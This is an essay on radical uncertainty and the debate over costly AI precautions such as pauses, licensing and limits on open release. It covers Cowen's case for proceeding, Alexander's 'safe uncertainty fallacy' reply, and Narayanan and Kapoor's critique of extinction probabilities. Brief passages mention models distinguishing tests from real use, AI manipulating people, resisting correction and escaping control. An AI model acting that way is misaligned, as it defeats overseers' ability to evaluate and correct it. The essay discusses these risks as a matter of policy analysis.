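# Radical uncertainty as a reason for or against costly AI precaution

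## What radical uncertainty is, and what makes an AI precaution costly

Economists use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people have to act without well-founded probabilities and, in the strict sense, without even a full list of what might happen. Since 2023 the idea has been part of a debate about how governments should treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There is no agreed way to calculate the chance that such systems will cause a catastrophe. Some economists and computer scientists conclude that governments should not impose expensive restrictions based on a guess. Others conclude that not knowing the odds is a reason for such restrictions if nobody could undo the harm.

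The catastrophe in question is existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many accounts of it center on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It takes the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Humanity might survive such an event but live indefinitely under conditions it did not choose. Misuse could also lead to catastrophe, for instance if someone used AI to design a biological weapon that was previously beyond their skill. In February 2026, Computer Weekly reported the survey's conclusion that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence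 to say when or how later ones might.

AI systems have improved a great deal since then. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They also found that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour. By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Developers also use AI to build new AI systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, for a legal "speed limit" on that process. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the limit internally. Testing has also become less trustworthy.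 Bengio and colleagues note that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. In roulette, for example, nobody knows where the ball will land, but a European wheel has 37 pockets, and the chance of any one of them is 1 in 37.

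Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can know the frequencies. He thought this happens mostly because a situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. Later writers called this Knightian uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), defines it more narrowly, as cases in which people can list the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. A record company with a catchy song by an unknown singer is in roughly this position, because whether the song becomes a hit depends on social influences that nobody can foresee.

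Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King popularized the phrase in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), which observes that people often do not know even what kinds of thing could happen. In 2019, for example, scientists expected a new epidemic at some point, but hardly any shopkeeper planning for 2020 considered that the government might order shops to close. In a short paper with the same title, Kay (2020) adds that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

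Kay and King use "radical uncertainty" more broadly, for everything that people can neither look up nor describe with a known probability distribution. That is largely a new name for what Knight had already described, so the narrower sense, in which the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, is more useful.

Writers on AI often blur the difference between not knowing how likely each outcome is and not knowing all the possible outcomes. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, imagines a reader asking about "radical uncertainty" over whether a plane can land safely. But there are only two possible outcomes in that case, and both are known. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, calls the approach of an alien starship radically uncertain and then lists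 ways the visit could end. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in *Dark Speculation* (2025). A government that has no probabilities can still compare the worst outcomes of different policies if its list of outcomes is complete. Otherwise, it cannot be sure that it has identified the worst outcome, or the best, since some of the missing outcomes may be benefits.

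Many economists reject the distinction between risk and radical uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This view rests on an argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Kay recounts. Ramsey argued that anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities is open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose you would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells you both, you pay $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather.

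Kay replies, correctly, that rational people do not bet on most things, but a government cannot avoid having an AI policy, since doing nothing is also a policy. Sunstein has a better answer. He grants that people's choices reveal probabilities of a sort, as do those of his two Labradors, but this does not mean that anyone has good grounds for the numbers. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Anyone can likewise state a probability that AI will cause human extinction, but people dispute whether the grounds for that figure are strong enough to justify a policy.

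In a middle case, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, people can defend a range for the probability, say 1% to 5%, but no particular figure within it.

### Weighing a precaution

The standard way to weigh a policy is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the policy's expected value. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 counts as a loss of $100.

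The probability in this sum may change as evidence comes in. The prior is the probability someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the one they hold afterwards. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, a positive result raises the probability that a patient has the disease from a prior of 1% to a posterior of about 9%. Weak evidence leaves the posterior close to the prior, wherever the prior came from.

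One can also reverse the calculation to find the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which a precaution is worth exactly what it costs. If a precaution costs C and removes a share e of the chance of a loss L, it breaks even when the chance of that loss is C / (e × L). A precaution that costs $1 billion and fully prevents a $100 billion loss breaks even at 1%. If it only halves the chance of the loss, it breaks even at 2%.

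This sometimes makes a precise probability unnecessary. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say what the exact benefit is, but the regulation is justified because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. He concedes that the method fails when the range is too wide, as when a technology's possible harms run from nothing to human extinction and its possible benefits are also vast. Extinction also makes L so large that the break-even probability can become tiny. The decision may then depend on whether the true chance is 1% or 0.01%, and people find estimates of such small probabilities the hardest to defend.

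A choice or a harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it once they see its effects. Felling a 300-year-old oak is irreversible because a replacement would take 300 years to grow. When a choice is irreversible and waiting would bring information, keeping the choice open has some value, called option value.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that a country can either clear for farming or leave standing. In a version with simple numbers, farming is worth 120 if the country clears the forest now and 110 if it clears it in a year. The standing forest is worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability, and a survey during the year will show which. Keeping the forest permanently therefore has an expected value of 110, so a government that had to make a final decision now would clear it. If the government waits, it keeps the forest in the good case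 (200) and clears it in the bad case (110), for an expected value of 155. The option value is 155 − 120 = 35. Without the survey, the government would lose 10 by waiting and learn nothing about the forest's value.

A pause in AI training is only partly like leaving the forest alone. Developers can start again later, but waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that, with global warming, a country can neither recover what it spends on controlling emissions nor reverse the warming that builds up while it delays. Similarly, a patient who dies during an AI pause cannot benefit from a drug that a later model helps to find.

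### What each precaution gives up

A precaution is costly when it gives up large expected benefits to avoid a possible harm. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to precaution, says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

While a pause in training lasts, the world goes without whatever the next models would have contributed. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a call in November 2026 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for a pause on training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on the same panel that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", which would also mean a loss of liberty. A permanent ban gives up far more. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*,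 describes proposed US legislation that would permanently ban building artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Developers have also entered the debate, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

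Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or sells a powerful model. This causes delays and probably also reduces competition somewhat, because small firms find it harder to pay for compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for something close to licensing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they say that governments can constrain the most advanced development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

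Limits on open release stop developers from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download and alter. Companies, researchers and hobbyists who would have built on the model for free lose that chance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use these limits as their example of a costly policy, and ask whether a government could persuade those people to make the sacrifice for the sake of a speculative future risk. But open release is irreversible, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a government can lift a ban the next year.

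Public spending on safety research need not stop anyone from building anything. Its cost is whatever else the money would have bought.

Both sides can agree on measures that are cheap, or that would be worth having anyway, without settling how probable a catastrophe is, so the dispute doesn't concern them. Sunstein remarks that people might as well pay a single dollar if it would remove a potential catastrophe of unknown probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but support policies that do good on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which takes the prospect of powerful AI within a few years much more seriously, also prioritizes investments that are valuable across many scenarios.

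### The two arguments

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Opponents of costly precaution consider the first risk more pressing, while supporters are more concerned about the second.

A1. A government should impose a costly restriction only if it can show the people who bear the cost that the expected benefit is greater.

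A2. To show this for a restriction meant to prevent existential catastrophe from AI, the government needs a well-founded probability of that catastrophe.

A3. Nobody has a well-founded probability of that catastrophe.

A4. Therefore, governments should not impose costly restrictions on AI in order to prevent existential catastrophe.

The argument for costly precaution needs more premises.

B1. Advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and this possibility is credible, not merely imaginable.

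B2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe, whereas a government can lift a precaution when people know more.

B3. Nobody has a well-founded probability of the catastrophe, and conclusive evidence may come too late to act on.

B4. Costly precautions, such as a pause in training, would make the catastrophe less likely.

B5. When B1 to B4 hold, a government should accept large costs to guard against the harm.

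B6. Therefore, governments should accept large costs to guard against existential catastrophe from AI.

The conclusion A4 does not imply that AI is safe, and it allows restrictions that a government can justify on other grounds, such as fraud or cyberattacks. B1 has to include the word "credible" because otherwise the argument would oblige governments to prepare for every disaster that anyone can describe, including an alien invasion.

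Both sides agree that no one has a reliable number, since A3 is also the first half of B3, but they disagree about which side needs one to make its case. A1 and A2 place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, while B5 shifts much of it to those who want to press ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first position on democratic grounds, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Sunstein comes close to B5 when he calls strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, provided that waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

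Bounded uncertainty is a problem for both arguments. Suppose a precaution breaks even at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and everyone could agree the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 20%. The precaution would then be worth its cost throughout that range, and A2 would be false, because the government could make its case without a single well-founded figure. If everyone could instead agree on a range wholly below 0.1%, the precaution would not be worth its cost, and it would be hard to see why B5 should override that result. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can defend even a range.

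## Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead, and Scott Alexander's reply

Opponents of costly precaution usually ask for a well-founded probability of catastrophe before a government acts. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that nobody can provide one and that society should go ahead with AI anyway. He made this case on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the month of the open letter in favor of a six-month pause. Scott Alexander accused him of a fallacy within days.

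### Cowen's argument

Cowen thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, in which their country dominated the world and technology changed slowly. AI is now speeding up technological change, and the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. He compares AI with the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw this, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea of what it would bring. Cowen still thinks anyone who could rerun history would choose to have the press.

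Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism". If people cannot predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, then every specific future they describe is unlikely, including extinction. He grants that extinction is a distant possibility, but says all the other possibilities are distant too, so he sees no reason to be especially impressed by this one.

Cowen also argues that clever people grow more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from a blank slate, because destruction is easy to describe ("boom!") but nobody can describe in advance how the laws, firms and habits of a world with advanced AI would fit together. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society. He is especially scornful of "nine-part" arguments from LessWrong, the forum where much of the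 early discussion of AI risk took place.

Cowen has a point about long arguments. If a conclusion depends on nine steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of holding, or 13% if each step has an 80% chance. But a 13% chance of extinction would still be alarming, so the length of the argument isn't enough reason to dismiss the risk.

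Cowen then considers whether anyone should board a plane without knowing if it can land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability is ending anyway. Societies can go through the upheaval with the benefits of AI or perhaps with no benefits at all. He adds that AI might help against other existential risks and prolong American leadership. If the United States waits, China may develop the technology first, and Cowen has no faith in an international agreement when governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

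Cowen opposes halting or slowing AI, but he supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. He has funded some of this research through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes Cowen's argument as the inference that because we have no idea how AI will go, it will be fine. He calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He can't tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument would be, so he considers three possible versions.

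On one reading, Cowen relies on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Very few things could have killed humanity and none has, so only a strong argument should move anyone away from a very low estimate, and under radical uncertainty nobody has one. Alexander asks which past cases are similar. If AI is a major invention, the rate is about 0%, since there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none killed everyone. But AI could also be classed as a more intelligent successor to an existing species. Each of the dozen or so successors since *Australopithecus* wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate of about 100%. Writers on LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it.

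The successor species are a poor comparison for AI. *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and when one species gradually evolves into another, its descendants have not killed it off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, uses a better example, the Neanderthals, whom *Homo sapiens* did displace, but the Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens* either.

The record of inventions is less reassuring than it looks, because survivors would always find that no earlier invention had killed everyone, even if inventing things had been quite dangerous. A clean record of a hundred cases also doesn't imply a 0% risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude but standard correction, adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the tally, which gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. A 1% chance of extinction would justify a good deal of expensive precaution, provided the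 precaution worked.

There is still a case for treating AI as one more invention. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist Noah Smith points out that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including synthetic biology, social media and video games so absorbing that nobody has children. If people acted on every such story, they would never invent anything. This is a good reply to someone who has only a story, but a weaker one to someone who gives a reason for thinking AI is unlike earlier inventions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen almost line by line, gives such a reason. Printing presses and steam engines were tools that people used for their own purposes. A system more intelligent than its makers, and able to pursue goals by itself, would not be merely a tool, so the good record of tools may be poor evidence of how it would turn out.

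In Alexander's second version of the argument, there are a hundred ways things could go and doom is one of them, so the chance of doom is 1%. He illustrates this with an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. The aliens may want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus, or they may be long dead. One can list dozens of other possibilities, add "the aliens kill all humans" at the end, and conclude that the chance of the last is about 1%. Someone who thought of more possibilities could get it below 0.5%.

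If we give every outcome equal weight, the probabilities depend on how finely we divide the list. With three outcomes, in which the aliens are friendly, indifferent or hostile, hostility has a one-in-three chance. If we distinguish 98 kinds of friendliness, there are 100 outcomes and the chance of hostility falls to 1%. If we instead distinguish 98 kinds of hostility, it rises to 98%, though we have learned nothing about the aliens in either case. Equal weights make sense for the faces of a die because we know something about how dice are made, but nobody has that sort of knowledge about starships or advanced AI.

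Mowshowitz makes a related point about what counts as a "specific scenario". Many different detailed futures end in extinction, so extinction need not be improbable even if each of those futures is. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. In Mowshowitz's own example, someone who saw the first humans master fire could have forecast that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much that other animals valued, without foreseeing any later invention. He thinks systems that are smarter and faster than people, and can copy themselves, would by default take control of the future in much the same way. He may be wrong about that, but the reason would be some fact about AI rather than the difficulty of predicting details.

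The third version is a rule that a scenario without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the reasoning of doctors in early 2020, who took the lack of studies showing that the new coronavirus could spread between people as a reason for calm. Nobody had yet done a study, so the lack of evidence meant very little.

Cowen accepts that extinction is possible, so he doesn't hold this view. Alexander also doesn't address a similar but more respectable position, which Narayanan and Kapoor defend. A government could require proof before it restricts people, whatever its officials privately believe about AI. In the same way, a court requires proof before it punishes, so it can acquit a defendant without believing that the defendant is innocent. A government that follows this rule doesn't have to claim that the danger is small.

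### Does ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander also makes a mistake about what a totally uncertain person should believe. He writes that such a person should assign a 50% probability to the claim that "bloxors are greeblic", and that anyone who gives a different figure for AI must be relying on something besides uncertainty.

Someone who knows nothing about AI can't give a 50% probability to each of the claims that it will cause human extinction, that it will make nearly everyone rich, and that it will do neither. Only one of these can be true, and the probabilities would add up to 150%. Giving each a third would work for this list, but a longer list would need different numbers. Alexander found the same problem when he counted the ways a starship's visit might end. Ignorance is no more a reason to say 50% than to say 1%, and in Frank Knight's view it doesn't justify any number.

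The rest of Alexander's complaint holds. Cowen's "distant possibility" is a vague estimate, and Alexander reasonably asks whether it means 33%, 5% to 10%, or 1%. Even if nobody knows how likely extinction is, it doesn't follow that extinction is unlikely. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says no one can make. Alexander's own estimate of 33% isn't much better supported. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't show how he arrived at the number.

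### If nobody can stand still

Cowen replied in one item of a list of links, *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called Alexander's essay "a gross misrepresentation" and said it left out Hayek, Knightian uncertainty, historical reasoning and China. His main complaint was that it ignored his point that "this is all happening anyway".

Knightian uncertainty doesn't help Cowen, because if nobody can give extinction a well-founded probability, "pretty unlikely" has no better support than 33%. His complaint about inevitability is fair, however. Alexander responds to the premise that AI is inevitable only with a joke, that American society excels at strangling innovation and has finally met a problem that obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. The joke may contain a serious claim, since governments do sometimes stop technologies. But Alexander does not argue that they could stop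 AI, and he does not discuss what would be lost by waiting.

Cowen gives several reasons for thinking they couldn't. Language models are popular and cheap to run, have business and military uses, and, unlike cloning, don't disgust people. Several institutions already have them, and open-source versions exist. He also saw "remarkably little panic" in Washington and didn't expect that to change. This last point is much weaker now that senators have before them a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, but the others have held up well.

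Even if Cowen is right that upheaval is unavoidable, a slower or safer upheaval may still be possible. Mowshowitz agrees that AI will keep advancing, and returns to the plane analogy. If everyone will eventually have to board a plane, he would rather spend the time before departure making planes safer. To illustrate the stakes of the race with China, he supposes, without endorsing the figures, that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. On those figures America should go first, but anyone recommending this would be recommending a 50% chance that everyone dies. Mowshowitz objects to treating an undefined risk as if it were almost zero.

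A deeper difficulty for Cowen is that his case depends on predictions he has told his readers nobody is good at making. To show that waiting is more dangerous, he has to compare a world that has advanced AI with one that doesn't have it yet. He says that AI could strengthen the United States and help with other existential risks, but these are predictions about the medium-term effects of a radical technology. Formal rules exist for choosing between dangers on both sides when nobody has probabilities, but Cowen doesn't use one. He relies on the good that technology has done in the past, so he is again arguing from a base rate.

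Aschenbrenner, whose posts on alignment Cowen had been recommending, is the most interesting of the critics because he accepts so much of Cowen's case. He agrees that AI is coming, that the United States must stay ahead of China and that the good will probably outweigh the bad. He also accepts the demand for historical reasoning, and applies it to nuclear weapons. He argues that AI doing the work of 100 million of the world's best researchers would be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. During the Cold War, false alarms nearly led the United States to launch its missiles. A country that builds such a weapon needs reliable command and control over it, and nobody has a convincing technical plan for controlling systems more capable than people. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years.

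He proposes a crash program of alignment research, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Independent auditors would also test powerful models, and developers would promise not to deploy any model that had catastrophic abilities and failed its safety checks. Developers would lose little unless the auditors found a problem.

Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen in opposing the six-month pause, but for different reasons. He expected developers to spend the six months preparing a larger training run, and he thought that raising the alarm over models that were not yet dangerous would make people less willing to listen in the future. He did not rule out a temporary pause later if testers found credible evidence of an imminent threat. One can therefore reject Cowen's argument from ignorance and still oppose the six-month pause.

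He also attacks the claim that no one can predict these things. A year earlier, when the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky suggested that human-level AI might arrive soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Karnofsky turned out to be closer to right. Many of those who foresaw the rapid progress were building the systems, and some of them, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because they thought it was doing too little about safety. This is a decent reply to the view that all such forecasts are worthless, but it gives less support to forecasts of catastrophe. People who predict what models will be able to do can find out within a year or two that they were wrong and learn from it, while nobody can practice predicting extinction that way.

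### The demand for a model

Cowen soon raised a different objection, saying on the podcast EconTalk in 2023 that, as far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious discussion of existential risk from AI had not produced a single model. He invited people worried about this risk to join "the discourse of science" by writing down their assumptions for others to examine. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* drew attention to a prediction market on whether he would acknowledge by October 15, 2023, that someone had built such a model.

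According to *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, people worried about AI mostly ignored Cowen's request for a model. Its author eventually tried to build one, after at first suspecting that a model would have enough adjustable parts to produce any answer and that Cowen would not be open to persuasion anyway. The first concern is serious. Epidemiologists can check a model of an epidemic against past epidemics, but there are no comparable cases for checking a model of human extinction, so its output depends heavily on the modeler's judgments.

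Writing the judgments down in a model is still useful because it can show people what they disagree about and what they could test, even though it won't settle the probability of extinction. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* builds on an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and discusses the order in which dangerous abilities might appear. If AI systems come to understand their own situation before they become good at long-range planning, they might try to manipulate people clumsily enough to get caught, which would give everyone a warning. If other advanced abilities come first, people could face capable systems that do not fully understand the world or their own place in it. Participants in the discussion also wanted to break these abilities into measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda.

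By November 2023 Cowen was asking for refereed research as well. In a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, he contrasts the case for AI doom with the case for climate change, which rests on a large peer-reviewed literature. He remarks that stopping a major technology on the basis of so little confirmed research might count as pseudo-science in another context. Yet he also mentions a Stanford economist, evidently Charles Jones, who had weighed the risk of extinction against the gains from AI, and admits that readers of that study "still end up pretty scared". Jones's model takes the chance of catastrophe as an input rather than deriving it, so Cowen could say that the derivation, which he most wanted, was still missing.

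Cowen doesn't meet the standard he sets for the pessimists. In the same column he asserts that AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science would help against the other dangers. He then concedes that nobody has a scientific way to measure the net effect. If the lack of refereed models counts against the pessimists, it counts equally against this claim, which much of his case for going ahead now depends on.

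In 2025 a blogger published a long critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and argued that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. Referees might well have caught some of the problems before the scenario reached a large audience, most of whom will never read the critique. But the forecasters had published their assumptions, as Cowen asked in 2023, and this allowed the critic to find the errors. The model also forecast when powerful AI would arrive, so a mistake in it is little evidence about whether that AI would be safe.

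### Market tests and Cowen's position in 2026

In the Bloomberg column, Cowen also proposes a market test. If AI were going to end the world, he argues, investors could profit beforehand by betting on falling and volatile markets, but few experienced traders make those bets. When he asks pessimists whether they have changed their own investments, they almost always say no.

Most people who worry about AI doom, however, think it is far from certain. Aschenbrenner's figure of 5% over 20 years is about 0.26% a year. A lender who took that seriously would want roughly a quarter of a percentage point more in interest, which would be hard to distinguish from other changes in interest rates.

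Cowen was still pressing the point in September 2026, when the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) offered an answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He hears people worried about safety mostly advise buying AI stocks, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes dangerous. "Buy Nvidia" was good advice. Aschenbrenner went on to found Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI. Optimists make the same bets, which Yglesias finds a little embarrassing for the worriers, but the investors who really disagree with the worriers are those who think AI is a bubble.

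Six days later, Cowen (2026) linked in *Wednesday assorted links* to a social media post about bonds. According to the post, lending at 5% makes no sense if AI will bring either ruin or an enormous boom. After ruin nobody would repay the loan, and in a boom the lender would have done far better in stocks. Interest rates should therefore soar. This is a better test than asking who has bet against the market, but low rates would be evidence against an enormous boom as well as against ruin, so they can't show that AI will be both powerful and safe.

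Cowen has hardly changed his view on whether anyone could halt AI. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page lists a March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, on why the government should not slow AI down when America's enemies won't. That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." Even if some of the large AI companies went bankrupt, he expects the foundation on which they build models to survive and keep growing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash.

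Cowen has also added a fiscal crisis to the dangers of delay. In a keynote posted on the blog New Savanna as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he describes AI as "plan A" for avoiding one. But he expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on growth to about half a percentage point, raising it from 2% a year to 2.5%. On that forecast, delaying the gains by a year would leave incomes roughly 0.5% lower. That is a lot of money across a whole economy, but a modest price for any measure that noticeably reduced a real chance of extinction. His low forecast therefore makes his case depend more on China and on the claim that a pause wouldn't work.

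Cowen's view of agnosticism has shifted a little. Speaking at Google DeepMind in July, he predicted that people would have to rebuild nearly every institution, and that much of London's professional class would lose its position within about 25 years (Cowen 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*). With a change that large, he said, one should be broadly agnostic, and "if you're agnostic, you ought to be worried", because things feel pretty good now and can always get worse. He was talking about jobs and politics, not extinction, and he still expects strong AI to do more good than harm. But he gave no reason why agnosticism should make people worry about losing professions and not about extinction.

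## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that extinction probabilities should not guide policy

Cowen calls extinction unlikely, and critics could fairly ask how he knows. Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, make a more careful argument that doesn't depend on the risk being low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, they argue that nobody's estimate of the risk is good enough for a government to act on. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, or to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

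Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for the evidence behind AI extinction probabilities. Probabilities usually come from some method, they argue, so people trust even those that are guesses. If the two announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence before taking the figure seriously.

### Three ways to defend a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by induction, by deduction or by appeal to personal judgment.

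Induction means reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Alexander also struggled to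 find a base rate for AI.

Deduction needs a reliable theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Real cases are rarely this simple, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a mixture of induction and deduction works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

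This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has equations for either. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their calculation would not show whether people could control such an AI.

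Even plentiful data on smaller events isn't enough to estimate the chance of extinction without a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose frequency falls very regularly as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the trend holds as death tolls increase by a factor of about 1,000 and would have to continue over a further factor of about 10 million. If the line curved slightly downward, the answer could be 1,000 times lower.

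*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses priors and evidence to contrast AI with asteroids. People who start with very different priors about an asteroid will end up close together, because observations of its orbit bear directly on whether it will hit. But another year of AI progress without a catastrophe is about what both optimists and pessimists expected. If one person's prior is 1% and another's is 50%, and the evidence is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, their posteriors are still 1% and 50%. Some evidence may even drive them further apart. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, a pessimist may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while an optimist may welcome the discovery as a warning that will prompt regulators to act.

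The essay is right about uneventful years but goes too far in concluding that more data won't help. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which is just as critical of extinction probabilities, recommends experiments on whether models above a certain level of ability resist correction. Such resistance would surprise a pessimist less than an optimist, so finding it should make both think extinction more likely, though it wouldn't produce a precise probability.

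Forecasters who have neither similar cases nor a theory to draw on can offer only their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament they regard as the best of its kind, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the expert forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The participants' written reasons were much like anyone else's speculation. One they gave was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

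The wording of a question can affect a probability estimate more than the respondent's knowledge does. In survey results that titotal discusses, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers instead mentioned a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

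Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger knows far more about these systems than most people do, but Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what, apart from his judgment, makes the figure 10% and not 1%.

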